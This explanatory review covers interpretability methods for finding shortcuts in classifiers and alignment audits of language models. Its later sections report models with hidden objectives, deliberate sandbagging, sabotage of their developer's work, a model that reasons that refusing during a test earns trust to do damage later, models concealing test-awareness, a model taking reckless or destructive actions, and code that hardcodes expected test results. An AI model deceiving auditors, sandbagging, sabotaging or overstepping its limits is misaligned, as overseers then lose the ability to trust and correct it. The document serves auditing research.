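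GPT-2's ACAC was 33.14 points, meaning that the model went from classifying about a third of the reviews correctly to classifying them incorrectly, on net. This behavioral test had established that the model used the names as a shortcut before the search of its internals began. The search could then show where the model processes the names.

### The parts of GPT-2

GPT-2 represents each token as a list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer uses the stream to compute an output, which it adds back. The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. The model computes its answer from the stream at the last token.

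Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time and transform what is already in its stream. An actor's name in the middle of a review can affect the answer only if some attention head moves information from the name toward the last token.

### Path patching

Eshuijs and colleagues looked for these heads with path patching, which takes three passes through the model:

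1. Run the model on a review with a planted name and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the same review with a different name and store the outputs again.
3. Run the first review once more, but give one component the output it had in the second pass. Hold the components outside the path under study at their first-pass values, and measure how far the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" moves.

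If the preference changes a lot, the replaced component carries information about the name. Without the fixed values in the third pass, a change in an early layer would alter everything after it, and the result would mix the component's own effect with the effects of changes in later components.

The search identified a few attention heads, mainly head 2 in layer 11 (written 11.2), along with 10.10 and 10.6. All three are near the end of the model. According to the paper, such heads push the model toward a label before it has processed the whole review.

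A set of components that together produce a behavior is called a circuit. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their circuit by itself could restore 57% of the names' effect in one test and 69% in another. The circuit clearly matters, but the other 31% to 43% of the effect must depend on other parts of the model or on combinations with them. Path patching with swapped names also can't show that a head responds only to names. Head 11.2 might carry the word "dreadful" to the last token in the same way, and a competent classifier would need a head that does this.

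According to the paper's appendix, the most important heads also differed between trained models, so an investigator can't assume that head 11.2 in another classifier will contain the same shortcut.

### From heads back to words

Knowing which heads carry the shortcut makes it possible to ask which words those heads respond to. Eshuijs and colleagues call their method for this Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It relies on the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum with one term for each token it draws on. In simplified form, the score of token i is

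score(i) = aᵢ × (vᵢ · d)

Here aᵢ is the weight the head gives to the token, vᵢ is the information it would copy from that token, and d is the direction in the residual stream that favors "positive" over "negative". Suppose a head gives an actor's name a weight of 0.6 and the word "dull" a weight of 0.1. If the information from the name pushes toward "positive" with a strength of 2 and the information from "dull" pushes toward "negative" with a strength of 3, the name scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and "dull" scores 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. This head therefore favors a positive label despite the criticism.

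HTA uses only numbers that the model produces in an ordinary run, so it takes less computation than LIME or integrated gradients. Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with both and concluded that it is effective at detecting shortcuts. However, HTA requires knowing which heads to read, and they found these by swapping the planted names. This gave HTA an advantage in the comparison, because LIME and integrated gradients did not use that information.

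HTA also scores positions rather than words, so a high score on a surname may partly reflect the first name or an adjective before it, as with Du and colleagues' scores for BERT. This matters little for actor names because the cue is a few adjacent tokens.

Finally, the researchers switched off the shortcut heads, and the ACAC fell from about 30 points to about 6. This is stronger evidence than the scores because it shows that the model depends on these heads when a name misleads it. Switching off the heads is also a way to repair the model without retraining.

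### Features that a person can read

Attention heads are hard to interpret because one head may do several jobs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore searched for smaller units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few recognizable parts. (Auditors have since used the same tool to look for hidden behaviors.) For the internal numbers x at one point in the model, the autoencoder finds

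x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a small share of the features is active on any one token. For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x. The error term is what the features don't capture, between 1% and 15% of the variation.

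To score a feature, they estimate its indirect effect, which is how much the model's output changes if the feature takes a different value and the rest of the model reacts normally:

effect = m(input, with the feature changed) − m(input)

Here m is any number computed from the output, such as how much more likely the model is to produce "is" than "are". Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so a version of integrated gradients applied to features instead of words estimates all the effects. The estimates were close to the true effects in a check on 30 sentences.

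Features with large effects form the circuit. On sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's behavior, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons, the individual numbers inside the model. Raters gave the most important features in a later experiment 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may have more practice at this than most people.

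### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to remove a shortcut from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses using their online biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Because gender predicted the label perfectly, no example in that data, or in held-out data of the same kind, could show whether the classifier used gender or profession.

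Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Compute which features contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its own training data.
2. Have a person examine each feature, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it has anything to do with the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, train the final classification step again on the same data.

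The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant. For example, they removed one because it was active on words related to women in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept another because it was active on "RN" and "nurse".

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The paper reports how often the answers match a person's profession and how often they match the gender that went with each label in training. A classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time. The last two columns give the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and on people who break it, which can be calculated from these two figures because the four groups are the same size.

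| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Correct on male professors and female nurses | Correct on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Restricted to 20 chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
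| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier misclassified three quarters of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT raised accuracy on them by 60 points and lowered it by about 7 points on everyone else, as one would expect when a classifier loses a cue it relied on. After retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses.

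Selecting features by human judgment also worked as well as selecting them with access to the answers. Removing the 55 features that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced data (next-to-last row) gave almost the same results as SHIFT. Marks and colleagues wanted to try SHIFT with neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

### How much the investigators had to suspect

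SHIFT comes closer than the earlier methods to finding a cue that nobody already suspects. A challenge set, edited pronouns or TCAV would all require the investigator to suspect gender first. With SHIFT, the investigator reads 67 features and judges whether each one is relevant to the task. The procedure would have been the same if the cue had been the website a biography came from.

But the experiment did not test discovery under those conditions. Marks and colleagues chose the data so that gender would be the shortcut, and they judged the features themselves. People recognize gendered features more readily when they expect them. Gender is also easy to recognize and plainly irrelevant to the task. A feature for hospitals would be harder to judge, because nurses work there but so do some professors.

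SHIFT also doesn't include a way to confirm that it worked. The researchers could show that it did because they had a balanced test set with labels for gender and profession. Without one, an investigator who had removed 55 features would have to test the result another way, for example by editing pronouns, since the features had pointed to gender.

The second row of the table is another reason for caution, because that classifier reached 83.3% without anyone finding out what the original classifier had relied on. It uses only how closely a biography resembles 20 concepts chosen by the researchers, such as "patient", "clinic", "tenure" and "dissertation". An investigator who only wants a less biased classifier can therefore get much of the benefit by specifying which concepts it should use. SHIFT's advantage is that the features also reveal the shortcut.

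### Removal as a test of a diagnosis

Both studies ended by removing the suspected parts. This tests the diagnosis, because if the model used those parts for the shortcut, removing them should reduce the errors the shortcut caused. The result can still mislead in several ways.

Removing parts of a model may simply damage it. A classifier reduced to guessing would have an ACAC of zero, since misleading names could not make it worse. One safeguard is to remove an equal number of other parts for comparison. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) does this with ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, used to predict whether patients will die. Blocking features related to artifacts in the records improved the predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. If the improvement had come from making the model simpler, both changes should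 have helped.

A feature may also match a concept but have no effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Researchers often count a feature as found if its direction is close enough to the true one. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9% of the features that passed this test did nothing when Bal removed or strengthened them, because they were never active when the true feature was present. In a degraded autoencoder, up to 77% did nothing. An investigator who relied on resemblance alone could remove a "gender" feature and leave the shortcut intact.

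A successful removal, finally, does not prove that the features are accurate descriptions of what the model represents. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing them. A simple classifier for the known cue chooses which features to remove, in place of a person, and the score is

S = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

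The original SHIFT experiment would score 0.86 by this formula: (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9). A better autoencoder should separate gender from profession more cleanly and score higher.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this is often untrue. On artificial data, an autoencoder with exactly the right features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the recommended setting of ten removed features. With 50 or more removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, two of four autoencoders scored lower as their training progressed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this benchmark.

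This result concerns the automatic score, and a person who reads each feature might choose better than the simple classifier. But it means that a large drop in bias after removal is weak evidence that the removed features represent only gender. They may also represent other things, with enough gender information mixed in to cause the drop.

### Larger models

Pythia-70M and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested similar ideas on Gemma 2 9B. They trained simple classifiers on up to eight features each and picked three that did poorly when the type of text changed. A language model then ranked the features by relevance to the task, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on the new texts by 0.024 for one classifier and 0.052 for another. For the third, the researchers report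 an increase of 0.077 but interpret it as a sign that the classifier needed all eight features, so the change was presumably a decrease.

These gains were small compared with what the classifiers had lost. The main problem turned out to be features that were too narrow, rather than shortcuts. One classifier had to detect the phrase "living room", and its best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. A person following SHIFT would have kept this feature because it was relevant to the task.

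The same study also found a cue that nobody had planted, which makes it a better example of discovery. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, yet it was active mostly on periods and other punctuation. This led the researchers to check how the texts ended, and they found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space. There is no equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline here, because there is no second sentence to withhold, and few people would think to test the last character.

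Kantamneni and colleagues then checked whether they had needed the autoencoder. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on the model's internal numbers and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. Its strongest responses also pointed to punctuation. This shows that the cue was visible without sparse features, but not that they would have noticed it this way, because they already knew the answer when they made the check.

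Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the claim that neurons make poor circuits. An MLP layer computes a set of activations, then mixes them before adding the result to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies were wrong to treat the mixed outputs as neurons. When they repeated the verb agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B with the activations from before the mixing, circuits were about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. About 200 neurons then accounted for nearly all of the model's behavior on the task, which made neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from sparse features.

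If this holds for classifiers, an investigator could apply something like SHIFT without first training autoencoders, and without an error term that nobody can interpret. But a small circuit helps find shortcuts only if people can tell what its parts respond to. The agreement tests measure how many neurons a circuit needs, not whether a person could sort them into relevant and irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues gave up on neurons at that sorting step.

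Removal itself seems to work in larger models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that evaluate job candidates. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed when realistic details about the job were added. Where bias appeared, the models consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Using a simple artificial dataset, the researchers found the directions in the models' internal numbers that correlate with race and gender, and neutralized them while the models ran. The bias fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, and the models' general performance changed little.

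A behavioral test again came first, since only the realistic job descriptions showed that the bias remained. Unlike SHIFT, this method also requires someone to name the attribute in advance, because the artificial dataset has to vary it. It would not have found a preference for candidates from a particular university unless someone had looked for one.

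## Audits of language models with planted hidden behaviors

Alignment auditing is the search for tendencies in a chat model that nobody intended, such as flattering its users or favoring one country in policy questions. Auditors choose between the same two kinds of evidence as people who look for shortcuts in classifiers. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations, the numbers it computes internally.

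A chat model is harder to investigate than a classifier. Its answers are open-ended, so someone has to judge whether each one shows the hidden behavior, whereas an NLI model's answer is either right or wrong. There is no labeled test set like HANS on which a low score would reveal the behavior. A chat model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### A blind audit by four teams

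Nobody has a complete list of a real model's tendencies, so researchers test auditing methods on models with planted ones, much as Bastings and colleagues tested feature attribution with planted tokens. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a version of Claude that aimed for high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chat model's answers during training. It had learned of 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and it wrote answers to fit them whether or not users would want that. It did not disclose this when asked.

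Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams had training data as well as weights, so although the result seems to favor white-box tools, it doesn't show which of the two they needed. The black-box group had only one team, so its failure could also be partly bad luck. One technique that exposed the objective requires no access to activations. When auditors had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, the text sometimes revealed the model's hidden objective.

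People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes a rerun with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. White-box tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. The researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

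In the paper *Auditing games for sandbagging*, another team of auditors tried and failed to determine which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. They classified one model correctly using black-box techniques and probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. After they were also allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

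### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Each of these games had only a handful of targets. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 planted behaviors in four versions each. One behavior is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another is growing peppier as a conversation goes on, and a third is subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The versions differ in whether the model learned the behavior from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in whether its concealment is weaker or stronger.

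The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most setups it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

Ten guesses is generous, because an auditor could guess flattery or excessive agreement with users without interacting with the model. None of the 13 setups measures how often such guesses would succeed, so the success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for judging how good the audits are.

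Three of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the target. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message, as in the four-team audit. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.

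| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations held by Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |

The five white-box tools include sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer of the model would already predict. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The other two tools steer the target by adding a fixed direction to its activations while it writes. One pushes it toward honesty and the other toward the kind of answer that a confession would begin with. The average effect of these tools depended on the type of target:

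| How the target learned its behavior | Concealment | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 34% with or without them |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Across all four types, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. Honesty steering is much of the reason, because agents with that tool succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The reported figures imply that the other four white-box tools averaged 38% to 39%, about three percentage points better than plain chat.

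The best black-box tool, batch text completion, was just as uneven. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of model that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. Part of its success probably comes from how the researchers planted the behavior, because a model trained on documents about its own behavior may continue a raw text in the style of those documents. On the hardest type of model, which had learned from conversations and had stronger concealment, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

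The comparison between black-box and white-box tools is also somewhat uneven. The sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the activation oracles always read the target's activations on the same 50 general prompts, while the batch tools tried up to 100 new inputs at a time, and the agent could guide them with a hint. This difference matters when a behavior appears only in special circumstances. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover the model that praises Anthropic researchers. With batch user sampling, the target generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. The agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

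White-box tools helped the auditing agent with a model that is skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box methods, batch prefilling and batch text completion.

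Black-box audits can also depend heavily on what the auditor already suspects. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that such audits detected a narrow planted loyalty only when the auditor knew whom it favored, and usually missed it even then.

### Why evidence did not become a diagnosis

Sheshadri and colleagues separately checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behavior. Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

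In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, agents never called it. When they had prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have written anyway. Among the models trained on documents, batch text completion reliably revealed some behaviors that agents found only about 15% of the time when they had to write each input themselves. Much of the advantage of the batch tools may therefore come from doing work that the agent would otherwise have to do.

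Tools also led agents to ask fewer of the questions that would have worked. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of those that did question it were testing ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with plain chat almost never raised. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat, but they found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for plain chat. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

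Finally, agents did not always understand the evidence. One planted behavior is writing programs that contain the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoders showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries explicitly described the peppy model's rising enthusiasm, and the agents mistook it for flattery. These connections are obvious to anyone who already knows the planted behavior, so the separate check of the tools' output was an easier test than the audit. The graduate students who read influential film reviews without highlights had similar trouble recognizing what the evidence showed.

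The third problem also arises without white-box evidence or small agents. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own behavioral audit on five versions of Claude. Three sabotaged the company's work and had not been trained to conceal it. An automatic auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and then a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automatic auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

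Summaries of single conversations almost always identified the sabotage, and the researcher found it by reading those with the highest scores for concerning behavior. The auditor lost this evidence when combining thousands of summaries, possibly because all five models, including the two harmless ones, also misbehaved in minor ways. The scores alone would have distinguished all three sabotaging models from the version of Claude that Anthropic had released.

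### Planted shortcuts in medical answers

An audit by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, is closer to the earlier work on classifiers. They planted shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B and had it answer multiple-choice medical questions. Depending on the version, the model tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients or choose low doses for Asian patients. They used matched questions without the cue to confirm that the cue was responsible. The "model organism" in the title is a model with a planted behavior that researchers use for such tests.

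The auditor, another language model, started with ten answers that showed the bias. It then had 15 turns to question the model being audited, and a judge scored its diagnosis from 1 to 5. Across 163 models, the auditor identified the race bias best and the age bias worst. All three white-box tools improved its scores on race, but honesty steering lowered its scores on age by 0.21.

The models were trained only on which answer to choose, so training did not teach them the reasoning they wrote out at test time. Some of that reasoning openly used the patient's race, gender or age. The more often it did, the better the auditor performed with black-box tools alone (the correlation was 0.79). These audits apparently succeeded mainly where the model's reasoning revealed the shortcut. The ten biased answers also helped the auditor a lot, because they showed it which kind of question to ask.

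### How well planted behaviors represent natural ones

A planted behavior may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, depending on how it got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until the models showed a given quirk about equally often. If only the strength of the behavior mattered, white-box tools should have worked equally well on all the models.

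The results varied widely. Investigators using activation oracles identified the quirk in about 41% of cases on average, but in only about 11% when the researchers had built the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a natural tendency would arise. The ranking of the other methods changed from one quirk to the next. The strongest results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor looking for a natural tendency may not have.

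Planting a behavior can also damage a model in other ways. Because of an error in the training data, an earlier batch of AuditBench models sometimes wrote an invented user's reply after their own, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain them. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each of their medical models still resembled the original. One white-box tool showed fewer bias-related words in the gender-biased models that had kept more of their chat ability, but more such words in the race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. Damage from training can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it would on a normal model.

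Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behavior that arose on its own instead of planting it. When Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the inputs were renamed "a" and "b". The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, which is a shortcut in the same sense as those of the NLI models.

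An automatic procedure called CHIVE found this example:

1. It collects 30 answers to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. A language model picks out unexpected behavior.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Each investigation is entirely a behavioral test, costs about one or two dollars, and doesn't require a person to name a cue beforehand.

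Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to evaluate white-box tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors, but here none improved the predictions. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result.

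The proposed explanation is that a planted behavior tends to show up as something foreign to the conversation. If a model has a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output included the names of the inputs or other factors that mattered, as well as the behavior, but rarely connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

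This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that weren't planted, but its scope is narrow. CHIVE keeps only behaviors that an edit to the prompt can explain, which favors behavioral tests. The tools were also limited to reading activations. Methods that replace activations, like the one Eshuijs and colleagues used to trace the effect of actors' names, were excluded because they would have come too close to running the experiment itself.

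### Models that recognize a test

The saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues studied did not try to fool the auditor, but one came close to explaining how a model could. When an employee demanded an unauthorized release of another model, the saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was real or a test, and noted that refusing in a test might earn trust and leave it freer to do damage later. It then refused, which an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted as good behavior.

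*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if models can recognize tests, finding no failures is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe. It recommends training probes to predict from a model's activations whether the model is in a test or in real use. A probe that does better than chance shows that the model has this information, but not that the model acts on it, just as an annotation artifact in a dataset doesn't show that a model has learned a shortcut.

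Developers have begun to report both behavioral and white-box evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that in behavioral tests the model said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. An auditor can count such remarks without any white-box tool. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, Anthropic reported that the model is often aware of being tested and does not always say so. Behavioral tests also showed that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Those tests alone could not have shown whether it was being careless, but analyses of its activations indicated that it is aware at the time that these actions are wrong.

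Findings about a model without planted behaviors are hard to check, because there is no known answer to compare them with. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, natural language autoencoders pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and Anthropic corroborated these cases with independent methods. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 present most examples of this kind with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

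The tools have also helped explain a natural fault whose cause researchers could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes how researchers used the tool to find the training data responsible. Some of that data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess this cause from a description of the fault, without any activations. But they already knew the cause when they wrote the description, and an auditor would still have had to search the training data to confirm the guess.
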